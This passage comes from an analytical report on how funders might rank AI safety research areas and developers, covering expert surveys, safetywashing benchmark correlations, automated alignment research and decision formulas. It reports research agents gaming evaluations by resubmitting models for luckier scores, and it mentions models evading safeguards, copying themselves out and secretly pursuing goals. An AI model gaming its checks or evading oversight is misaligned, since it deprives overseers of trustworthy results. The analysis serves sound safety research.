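Work on the risks of many AI agents interacting also did well. Theories of why deep learning works came near the bottom.

Another nine areas scored at least 4 for importance but much lower for tractability:

| Area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Supply-chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 |
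| Understanding how language models reason internally | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Security of model weights | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Eliciting what a model knows but doesn't report | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification (using weaker AIs to help train stronger ones) | 4.00 | 3.22 |

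Six of the nine concern security, which developers increasingly rely on to argue that their models are safe. Their low scores may only mean that $10 million is too little. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years, so a government with hundreds of millions to spend may learn more from this table than from the top five.

### How much the ranking can bear

Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, its average importance would have been 4.33 and its score about 18.4, below the areas ranked second through sixth. Lowering one of the second-ranked area's importance ratings by one point would move that area to fifth.

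Having more raters helps, but not enough to establish the ranking. Sixteen people rated detecting hidden capabilities, which came sixth with a score of 18.59. They largely agreed, but the published variances still imply a 95% range of roughly 17 to 20, which includes the scores of about a dozen other areas. That calculation treats the respondents as a random sample, which they weren't. Most of the people invited had published in the areas they might rate, and those who replied chose their own categories. Researchers tend to think their own subject is important, and some would benefit if funders agreed. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this bias.

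Multiplying the ratings causes a different problem because they are ordinal, which means they put answers in order without fixing the distance between them. If the researchers had numbered the answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, access control, in 44th place, would have dropped below tamper-proofing, in 48th, even with the same answers. The scale also compresses large differences, because respondents rated how strongly they agreed that a solution would "significantly reduce" risk, not how much it would reduce it. The highest score is less than five times the lowest, but one area could easily reduce risk a hundred times as much per dollar as another.

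The survey also leaves out much of what a funder needs to know. Respondents rated the importance statement on the assumption that people implement the solutions, so a method that no developer would accept can still score 5. They did not rate the chance that others would do the work anyway. An area could also score well if it would prevent accidents that kill hundreds of people but do little about a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic.

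The survey is better for drawing up a shortlist than for picking a single top priority. Few people rated capability testing or deep-learning theory, but the gap between their scores is too wide for one changed answer to close. An area with a low average score may still be worth funding if respondents disagreed about it. Twelve people rated AI architectures that developers could mathematically prove safe, and their answers varied more than those for any other area. This area ranked 45th, but a funder who finds the optimists' reasons convincing could sensibly support it.

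### Other surveys and agendas

More than 100 participants from 11 countries contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which combines proposals from governments, developers and academics. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates it under a committee that includes Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Both documents focus on points of broad agreement. O'Brien and colleagues note that the 2025 version doesn't rank its priorities, so it can't confirm or contradict their own ranking. It is more useful for judging which research developers might adopt, since those in China and the United States are more likely to accept work that scientists from both countries support. Contested ideas tend to be left out of a consensus, so an idea's absence is weak evidence of how valuable it is.

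*AI Security Priorities* (2026) uses a method closer to what a funder needs. Its organisers consulted more than 20 experts, 14 of whom scored priorities at a workshop, and published separate lists for importance and cost-effectiveness. The cost-effectiveness score accounts for the effort required and how much others are already working on the problem, which O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask about. Separate lists also prevent an expensive but vital project from being overlooked in the middle of a combined ranking.

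*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a larger study, with 272 participants, of the risks themselves. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views. Participants judged how severe each risk is and who should be responsible for it, but not how easy it is to reduce, so the results can inform estimates of importance but not of tractability. The experts disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment, where better estimates would also help most.

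The clearest conflict concerns scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI work that people can't check directly. In one proposal, two models debate and a person judges. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper from AISI, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call scalable oversight one of two leading candidates for making AI-run alignment research trustworthy, though they doubt that existing versions are good enough. O'Brien's survey respondents ranked debate 32nd and recursive reward modelling, another form of scalable oversight, 63rd. The difference may come from the time horizon, since the respondents were asked what $10 million could achieve in two years, while Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with systems that surpass humans.

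### Mapping who does the work

To estimate whether research would happen anyway, an analyst needs to know who is already doing it. The analyst can map this work by starting with a fixed list of research areas, such as O'Brien's 105, and recording three kinds of evidence for each.

The most accessible evidence is what companies publish. In 2024, Delaney, Guest and Williams, also at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorted safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by approach. They found few or no papers on multi-agent safety, an area that O'Brien's respondents later rated highly. But counting papers gives a month's work the same weight as a two-year project. Companies also keep some research private, especially on security, so they may be working on areas where they publish little.

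Grants show where outside money goes. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas and planned to spend $40 million, an average of about $1.9 million per area. The $10 million in O'Brien's tractability question is about five times that average. But grant totals leave out developers' in-house spending. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 1% of that went to safety, it would exceed the $40 million.

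Independent groups need a separate entry because they can study questions that companies would rather avoid. METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes test for dangerous capabilities. Redwood Research developed much of the work on AI control, which aims to keep systems safe even if they try to evade their safeguards. Its funders include Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Some groups need access to the newest models to do the work they are best suited to, so offering them access may achieve more than offering money.

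The analyst can then ask which gaps companies have reason to fill. A company loses customers if its agents obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page, so it will probably work on that problem without a grant. It has less reason to look for dangerous capabilities that its tests have missed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers may even benefit from understating a model's capabilities if rules depend on them. Outside support for finding missed capabilities is therefore less likely to duplicate work that companies would have done anyway.

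### Speeding up protection relative to danger

Research priorities also affect the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the idea of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. Even if people eventually build every possible technology, they may be safer if they develop a vaccine before someone engineers the virus.

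Sandbrink and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, turn this into a principle for governments and other funders. They cite as a precedent that governments have favoured low-emission technologies to reduce the damage from other ways of producing energy. Low-emission power substitutes for a riskier technology. Other technologies make a dangerous one safer to use, as monitoring does for AI agents, or defend against it, as better software security does against AI-assisted hacking.

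The value of a safety project depends on how much it shortens the time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and the arrival of protection against it. Suppose the capability is two years away and the protection is two and a half years away, leaving six months of exposure. A project that brings the protection forward by six months closes the gap. But if it also produces a threefold compute-equivalent gain, the capability arrives about five months sooner at the growth rates in the previous section, and five months of exposure remain.

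This approach requires the foresight to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones and the influence to change their timing, and both are scarce. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders fix them and attackers use them, so whether it reduces risk depends on who gets it first. Forecasting which abilities will emerge, the top area in O'Brien's survey, has the same problem. One respondent worried that such research would also help developers build more capable models and cancel out the safety benefit.

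### When safety work raises capability

Critics argue that this happens often. Their usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training strengthens the kind they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop it as a way to teach systems goals that are hard to write down. It later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract millions of customers, which intensified the race. Defenders can reply that developers also used the method to train models to refuse harmful requests, and that a company seeking a better product would probably have found it soon anyway.

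In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to settle such arguments with data. The title is their term for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and found the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This capability score explained about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings matched, with a correlation of 100% for identical orders and −100% for reversed ones.

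| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
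| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, so a developer could improve its scores on them just by training a bigger model.

If a safety property improves as models grow, ordinary commercial development will probably deliver much of that improvement, and a funder can fund other work. If the property gets worse, as resistance to flattery did, separate work on it becomes more necessary. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

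The study provides better evidence about tests than about research methods. Oversight researchers often use hard question sets like QuALITY to check whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger system. Stronger models answer more of these questions correctly, but that doesn't show that developing a better way to judge them is capability research. Ren and colleagues reply that existing tests fail to separate progress in oversight from progress in capabilities, which is a fair criticism of the tests. But correlations between benchmarks are far from enough to support their further conclusion that alignment theory has been counterproductive as a guide to research.

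Later work has found more problems with safety tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, which tests whether models recognise unsafe behaviour. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe cases, had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. The ability to leave safe behaviour unflagged had a correlation of only 0.16 with general knowledge across twenty models. That correlation had been 0.85 with nine models, so small samples can mislead. On another common measure, a rule that always gave the same answer scored better than five real models.

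*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those with the same capability label usually rank models similarly. But for refusal, bias and safety detection, the correlation between two benchmarks with the same label is frequently close to zero or negative. A safety method that improves results on one benchmark may therefore not improve them on another with the same label.

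Safety can improve through direct work on it, not only as a by-product of capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerability to attacks much more than general improvement would predict. Greater capability can also make a model more dangerous even when its behaviour is no worse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons, which GPT-2 could not.

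### What automated researchers can take over

AI systems can now do some safety research, which changes what is worth paying people to do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks.

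For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received scores on several benchmarks. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. Every comparison was with the same model before the new training, which rules out one form of safetywashing.

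For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. Optimising for just one benchmark didn't improve results on others, which is expected given the disagreement between safety benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. On all seven failures the researchers addressed, the agents found a better method than the researchers did, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents had an advantage, because they could learn from failed attempts and the researchers couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck helped. Surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

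In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten chosen failures, so the early version may have been much less safe than the released one. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its models can do this work.

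The low cost matters even if people could match the results. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips that train the model, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, less than one researcher's pay for an eight-hour day. When a failure already has several good benchmarks and quick experiments can reduce it, a human who proposes another training method adds something developers can soon get cheaply.

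People still chose the ten failures and the benchmarks. Agents can't optimise against a failure that nobody has noticed or learned to measure. Some failures may also appear only after a system has worked alone for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues worry that safety research could therefore fall behind capability research, which usually gets quicker feedback. Automation could then widen the gap that differential technological development is meant to close.

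Someone also has to judge whether a good score means a system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argued three months earlier that automated research could go badly wrong here even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve, so the remaining errors tend to be those that reviewers miss. The agents also share training data and habits of reasoning, so many studies can repeat the same mistake.

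An invented example shows how much shared assumptions matter. Suppose the chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals starts at 50%, and each of ten studies produces a result that is three times as likely if the model is safe. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 59,000. But if there is a 10% chance, even after seeing the results, that all ten studies rest on the same false assumption and provide no evidence, the chance that the model is secretly pursuing its own goals is still about 5%. Ten more studies with the same assumption would hardly change that estimate, while one person who found a way to test the assumption could change it a lot.

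Agents can also cheat. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. But those agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder could be harder to catch. People who can design and attack the checks on automated research will therefore become more valuable as developers use more of it.

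These results also make O'Brien's tractability ratings out of date, because respondents gave them when $10 million would mostly have paid for salaries. That sum buys about 67,000 hours of human research at $150 an hour, or 2.5 million hours of an agent's work at $4 an hour. Defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions, which ranked 51st, may now be far more tractable than respondents thought, but developers are also more likely to build them without outside help. A grant-maker would do better to fund finding new failures and building sound tests for them, since every automated researcher could then use those tests.

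## Combining the estimates into a ranking and testing it

A ranking needs a stated decision, as the first section's example showed. Suppose a funder wants to know where $5 million, spent over two years, would cut catastrophic risk most. For each possible target, the funder can multiply three estimates:

$$L = P \times \Delta \times q$$

$L$ is leverage, in percentage points of total risk. $P$ is the probability that the target is pivotal, meaning that the outcome depends on what it does. $\Delta$ is how far the risk falls if the target is pivotal and behaves or turns out differently, and $q$ is the probability that the effort causes that change. For developer A in the first section, this gives 0.5 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.4 points.

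| Term | For a developer | For a research direction | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | Chance that the danger arrives through its systems | Chance that nobody else would produce the result in time | Partly measured, from compute, test scores and lags |
| $\Delta$ | Fall in its chance of causing a catastrophe | Fall in total risk if developers use the result | Mostly judged, with some help from tests and incidents |
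| $q$ | Chance that the effort changes its conduct | Chance that the effort produces the result and developers adopt it | Almost entirely judged |

The value of $q$ depends on the effort as well as the target, so a grant for outside advice to a company and a job inside it need separate estimates. *15 levers to influence frontier AI companies* points out that senior insiders can affect how a company divides its compute and what it releases. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had only about 6,600 positions between them in 2025, and safety-minded employees have more influence when outsiders are also pressing the company.

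### Four invented targets

The funder is considering a large leading developer that rarely takes advice, a close second that is open to it, a small open-weight developer, and research on monitoring AI agents. The brackets show 90% ranges.

| Target | $P$ | $\Delta$ (points) | $q$ | Leverage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close second | 25% (17–38%) | 3 (1.5–6) | 20% (10–40%) | 0.15 (0.05–0.43) |
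| Monitoring research | 30% (15–60%) | 1 (0.5–2) | 40% (27–60%) | 0.12 (0.04–0.35) |
| Leader | 45% (35–58%) | 4 (2–8) | 5% (1.7–15%) | 0.09 (0.02–0.34) |
| Open-weight developer | 8% (3–20%) | 10 (5–20) | 10% (3–30%) | 0.08 (0.02–0.39) |

The open-weight developer has the largest $\Delta$ because withholding its weights would prevent a release that nobody can undo.

Multiplying the three lowest values, then the three highest, would make the leverage ranges too wide, since three independent errors seldom all point the same way. The leader's estimates could be wrong by factors of about 1.3, 2 and 3. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the product could be wrong by a factor of

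$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 1.3)^2 + (\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 3)^2} \approx 3.8$$

The close second comes first, but it doesn't take much to dislodge it. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumption | Central value | First place changes | New first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that advice changes the close second | 20% | Below 16% | Monitoring research |
| Chance that the close second is pivotal | 25% | Below 20% | Monitoring research |
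| Chance that nobody else develops the monitoring | 30% | Above 37.5% | Monitoring research |
| Chance that advice changes the leader | 5% | Above 8.3% | Leader |
| Fall in risk if the open-weight developer changes | 10 points | Above 18.75 points | Open-weight developer |

All five of those values lie inside the funder's own ranges. If the errors are independent, the close second has about a 39% chance of being the best target, monitoring research has 25%, and the other two have about 18% each. The close second is still the right choice for a funder who must pick one, although one of the other three is probably better.

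The funder wants the largest average reduction in risk, and ranking by average can give a different order than ranking by central value. The open-weight developer's range extends furthest above its central value, which raises its average to about 0.13 points, just above the leader's 0.12.

### How little a rank can mean

Statisticians have measured this problem in other rankings. *csranks* (2024), a guide to software for measuring it, uses countries' mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of school pupils. With about 95% confidence, the United Kingdom's true rank is between 7th and 23rd. Ranks near the ends are more certain, and the ranges for Mexico and Chile contain only two ranks each. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) describes hospital ratings that shift when a few outcome measures change, so money or patients may go to a hospital whose top rank is unstable.

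Compute is the best-measured input to $P$, but even there Google DeepMind had nearly a 40% chance of being ahead of OpenAI at the end of 2025, as the section on compute noted. Epoch AI doesn't publish that chance, so it takes a separate calculation from the medians and 90% intervals, given below in thousands of H100e. The calculation treats the two estimates as independent lognormal distributions, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviations of the logarithms are

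$$\sigma_{\text{OpenAI}} = \frac{\ln(2{,}185/1{,}251)}{3.29} \approx 0.170, \qquad \sigma_{\text{DeepMind}} = \frac{\ln(2{,}549/1{,}008)}{3.29} \approx 0.282$$

Dividing the gap between the medians by the combined standard deviation gives

$$z = \frac{\ln(1{,}743/1{,}583)}{\sqrt{0.170^2 + 0.282^2}} \approx \frac{0.096}{0.329} \approx 0.29$$

A bell curve has about 61% of its area below 0.29, so OpenAI had about a 61% chance of being ahead. The errors aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI assumes the same delay between chip sales and installation in both models. A correlation of 0.3 would raise the chance to 63%. Using Epoch AI's spending-based estimate for OpenAI instead gives a 54% chance. An analyst who scores OpenAI 5 out of 5 for compute and DeepMind 4 gives OpenAI a full-point lead based on odds not much better than even.

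*Uncertainty in Ranking* (Rising, 2021) suggests treating such results as a partial order, in which one item ranks above another only if their intervals don't overlap. Among Epoch AI's five developers, this rule puts OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic above SpaceXAI but ranks no other pair, which leaves 30 of the 120 possible orders. The rule is cautious. It doesn't rank OpenAI above Anthropic because their intervals overlap, even though the lognormal method gives OpenAI a 92% chance of having had more compute.

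The top-ranked target also tends to look better than it is. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with describing this "optimizer's curse" in 2006. Suppose four targets all have a true leverage of 0.10, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.04. The highest of the four estimates will average about 0.14, only because its error was the most favourable. A funder should expect the top target to be somewhat worse than estimated, and should be most sceptical when little evidence supports the estimate.

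### Errors in the scoring

Compute, revenue and capability are correlated because a developer with more revenue can rent more chips, train better models and then sell more. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a developer is the leader, and each of the three measures alone would double those odds. If the analyst treats the measures as independent, the odds become eight to one, a probability of 89%. If all three reflect the same fact, the odds are only two to one, or 67%. 80,000 Hours warns that informal scoring can lead to this kind of double counting. The three-term formula prevents it only if the analyst combines the measures into a single estimate of $P$ before multiplying.

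Correlations between the terms cause a less obvious error. American officials have ranked terrorist threats with a similar product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Cox (2008) objects in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that this formula ignores correlations between the three. Brown and Cox (2011) add in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that those correlations can reverse the ranking.

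That can easily happen to the close second. Suppose it takes advice while it is behind but stops listening when it is about to win, so that $q$ is 25% if it isn't pivotal and 5% if it is. The average is still 20%, because it has a 75% chance of not being pivotal. But the only advice that reduces risk is advice the company still follows when it is pivotal, so its leverage is

$$0.25 \times 3 \times 0.05 \approx 0.04 \text{ points}$$

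It falls from first place to last. MacAskill and colleagues note of their own framework that the expectation of a product usually differs from the product of the expectations. The safest way to fill in the table is to estimate $\Delta$ and $q$ assuming the target is pivotal.

Rivals' reactions can also change the ranking. Cox recommends two-level models, in which a defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. Suppose advice would cut the close second's chance of catastrophe from 10% to 7%, but would also slow it enough to shift 5 points of its probability of being pivotal to the leader, whose chance of catastrophe is 12%. Their combined risk would fall from 7.9 points to 7.4, a cut of 0.5 instead of 0.75. With $q$ at 20%, the leverage is 0.10 points, and monitoring research moves into first place.

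Decimal scores can make the targets look further apart than they are. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times the value, and recommends against putting weight on the absolute results. On that scale, the funder's first and last targets are about half a point apart. It would be more honest to say that all four targets are in the same range and that the evidence slightly favours the one ranked a close second.

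A ranking can leave out developers that are harder to score because they are poorly documented, such as the Chinese companies missing from Epoch AI's list of compute users. Giving these developers a wide range is better than omitting them, because a wide range shows that more information could matter.

Ease of access can also be mistaken for importance. Access affects leverage only through $q$, and a company whose staff accept every meeting may still not change its decisions. *Which audience is most neglected in AI safety communications*, a forum post, argues that people at AI companies already hear plenty of safety messages and that persuasion does little to overcome their incentives. The post also reports an unsuccessful search for a rigorous comparison of audiences by importance, neglectedness and tractability.

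### Scenarios, expert panels and prediction markets

Changing one number at a time misses events that would change several together, which scenarios handle better. For example, if open-weight developers caught up with the leaders, the small open-weight developer's chance of being pivotal might rise from 8% to 25%, and the close second's might fall from 25% to 15%. The small developer's leverage would then be 0.25 points and the close second's would be 0.09. If the original figures assume that the closed developers stay ahead, the funder should prefer the open-weight developer once the chance of its group catching up exceeds about 30%. Scenarios are more useful for testing a ranking than for producing one, because a scenario doesn't include its own probability and a vivid one can seem more likely than it is.

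Structured expert elicitation can supply some of the missing numbers. *Advanced AI Governance* lists surveys and the Delphi method among the ways researchers forecast AI progress. For a ranking, an organiser would ask each expert for $P$, $\Delta$ and $q$ separately. Separate estimates show where experts disagree, which an overall rating like the promise scores in O'Brien's survey can't do. For example, two experts might both rank the leading developer third, one because it ignores outside advice and the other because it is already careful. Checking those two reasons would require different investigations.

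Experts are probably least reliable on $q$, since estimating it requires predicting what particular people will decide. Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting as evidence that experts do slightly worse than random guessing at predicting the actions of leaders and combatants. But some forecasters in Tetlock's later tournaments beat chance comfortably, so past accuracy is a better reason than seniority to include someone on the panel.

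Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are useful more narrowly, for tracking which developer is expected to have the best AI model. In December 2025 the betting site Polymarket gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*. By 24 March, Anthropic's Claude was at 97% for best model at that time, according to PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026). This shows how quickly the expected leader can change, though one miss doesn't discredit the market, since a 74% favourite should lose about a quarter of the time.

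These markets also define the "best" model as the one that comes first on Arena's text leaderboard, according to the trade site DeFi Rate, so they don't measure danger. Arena and the Epoch Capabilities Index had different leaders in November 2026.

Some of the markets are also tiny. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), by a long-time supporter, says that markets become more accurate with more bettors, in both theory and practice, and that the big public sites now handle billions of dollars a month. Yet in late July 2026, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* showed a trading volume of only $194 on OpenAI and $1,400 on Google. One person could have moved those prices. An analyst can use a busy market as one input to $P$, but needs other sources for $\Delta$ and $q$.

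### Spreading the money

Uncertainty about which target is best isn't enough reason to split the money. If each dollar spent on a target achieves as much as the last, a funder who wants the largest expected reduction should spend everything on the close second, which would achieve 0.15 points, compared with 0.11 for an equal split among the four. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* illustrates constant returns with a pile of rubbish in a backyard, where the cost of hauling it away is roughly proportional to the amount removed.

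Advice and research usually have diminishing returns. Suppose the benefit from each target grows with the square root of spending, and the table gives the benefit of spending the full $5 million on that target.

| Division of the $5 million | Constant returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| All to the close second | 0.15 points | 0.15 points |
| Equal shares to all four | 0.11 points | 0.22 points |
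| Shares proportional to leverage squared | 0.12 points | 0.23 points |

The last row shows the best division under square-root returns, which gives the close second about 44% of the money. This division is barely better than equal shares, which ignore the ranking. When returns diminish this fast and the targets are this close, refining the ranking further would gain the funder almost nothing.

Splitting money works badly if projects need a minimum amount of funding. A research team that needs $3 million to build a monitoring system might achieve nothing with $1.25 million. Brown and Cox recommend diversification and hedging against uncertainty. A funder can do both without dividing the money equally by choosing projects that would fail for different reasons. Advice to two companies, for example, might fail for the same reason if both face the same commercial pressure.

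### When to investigate before acting

More information is worth gathering only if it could change the decision. In the invented example, a better estimate of the leader's chance of being pivotal could not change the decision on its own, because even if that chance were 58%, the top of its range, the leader's leverage would be 0.12 points, still below the close second's 0.15.

Learning whether the leader would listen is another matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that its new board takes advice seriously, in which case $q$ is 15%, and an 80% chance that it doesn't, in which case $q$ is 2.5%. The average is the 5% in the table. An enquiry that settled the question would let the funder choose the leader in the first case, for 0.27 points, and the close second otherwise:

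$$0.2 \times 0.27 + 0.8 \times 0.15 = 0.174 \text{ points}$$

That is 0.024 points more than acting immediately. If returns are constant, it is worth spending up to about $690,000 of the $5 million on the enquiry.

The enquiry's value falls sharply if its answer is unreliable. An enquiry that is right 80% of the time would indicate a receptive board in 32% of cases, and would be wrong in half of those. After such a result, the leader's leverage would be 0.158 points, hardly better than the close second's, so the enquiry would be worth less than $80,000. Delay also reduces the value. If a perfect enquiry took three months of a two-year programme and reduced every target's benefit by an eighth, the 0.174 points would fall to 0.152, and almost all of the gain would disappear.

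*What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (2019) describes the general case of an organisation that estimates the value of many projects, with some error, and carries out those with the highest estimates. Reducing the error raises the average true value of the projects it picks, even though the list of candidates stays the same. More accurate measurement is most useful when the candidates differ a lot in value but the current estimates are too noisy to show it.

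Investigating whatever is most uncertain by default would be a mistake. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) proves that choosing where to collect data by the size of the error alone can fall short of the best achievable result, even with very many candidates. Choosing by statistical significance alone can fail in the same way. A small grant can sometimes replace an enquiry, because working with a target shows how it responds. 80,000 Hours counts this as an extra reason to try problems that few people have worked on.

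### Who does the ranking, and who reads it

The people with the best information about AI developers often have a stake in the ranking. Former employees may own shares, evaluators may need a company's permission to test its next model, and researchers may benefit if their own subject scores well. Even Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute rests mainly on a memo from OpenAI, which Epoch AI calls potentially biased. Excluding everyone with a stake would leave few people who know enough to help.

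A small bias can decide the result. If the close second's advisers estimated their own chance of success at 20% when it was really 15%, the funder would choose them over better monitoring research. The advantage that narrowly defined targets have (see the first section) also leaves room for bias. The analyst can limit bias by fixing the targets and the formula before seeing any scores, publishing each contributor's interests, and asking someone who would gain from the opposite answer to estimate the same term. The analyst can then recalculate the ranking without the estimates from contributors who have a conflict of interest, to see whether the order changes.

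Publishing a ranking can change the facts it is based on. Brown and Cox point out that a forecast of where terrorists will attack can become wrong if they read it and attack somewhere else. Similarly, an AI developer that learned that evaluators ignore small companies could move its riskiest work into a small affiliate. A developer ranked "most dangerous" might show the ranking to investors as evidence that it leads the field, and rivals might hurry to catch up.

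Other funders may also follow the list too closely. Suppose four of them each have $5 million, and returns again grow with the square root of spending. They cut risk by 0.30 points in total if they all choose the close second, but by 0.44 if each chooses a different target. Publishing the ranking without spending figures would encourage them to choose the same target.

If the analyst keeps a ranking secret, nobody outside can correct a wrong number. 80,000 Hours publishes its ranking of world problems while saying it is "pretty sure" that the order is wrong in some ways. A ranking of developers could go further by putting targets in broad groups and giving the range for each term and the money already committed. Readers who disagree with one estimate could then recalculate the rest. The analyst can still withhold details that would help someone exploit the list, such as which companies evaluators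 don't plan to test.

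## Deciding when to revise a judgement

The funder in the previous section had only about a 39% chance of picking the best target, and some of the numbers behind that choice will be out of date within months. A funder should decide beforehand what news would make it reconsider, because people can usually explain a surprise in a way that fits what they already believed.

### Writing a judgement down

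"Entrant X is catching up" is hard to prove wrong, because its author can always say that X needs more time. A useful record includes a claim that somebody can check, the reasons for it, a probability, a review date and the events that would prompt an earlier review. An evaluator might write this about an invented entrant:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | X's best model, released or not, would match the highest Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score of three months ago |
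| How to settle it | Epoch AI's score for X's next release, compared with the frontier three months before that release |
| Reasons | X has little compute, and its last model was nine months behind |
| Probability | 10% |
| Review date | 1 March 2027 |
| Events that reopen it | A contract that doubles X's compute, or a strong result in an independent test |
| Decision at stake | Whether to ask X for early access to its next model |

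Recording the reasons for a judgement matters because a claim can turn out true for reasons its author never considered. If developer X caught up by copying a leader's published method, the estimate of X's compute may have been right, and the evaluator should revise the estimate of how fast methods spread.

One outcome can't discredit a 10% forecast, but several outcomes can discredit a group of such forecasts. An evaluator who makes twenty of them should expect about two to come true. If the probabilities are right and the events are independent, there is only about a 4% chance that five or more will.

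### Working through one update

Suppose X then does well in an independent test, and such a result is four times as likely if X is within three months of the frontier as it is otherwise. The evaluator started with odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying them by four gives

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times 4 = \frac{4}{9}, \qquad \frac{4}{4+9} \approx 31\%$$

X is probably still more than three months behind. But an evaluator who had decided to ask for early access once the probability of a smaller gap passed 25% should now ask.

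The factor of four might come from an 80% chance of a good result if X is close and a 20% chance if it isn't. A poor result would then lower the probability from 10% to about 3%. Before the test, there is a 26% chance that the estimate will rise to 31% and a 74% chance that it will fall to 3%, which averages out to the original 10%. An evaluator who raises the estimate after good results but ignores poor ones will eventually believe that every entrant is close.

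The factor is usually the least certain number in the calculation. If X trained on questions like those in the test, it might have had a 40% chance of a good result even if it were far behind. The factor would then be two, and the probability would rise only to 18%. A second good result on a similar test would add little, since the same training could explain both.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

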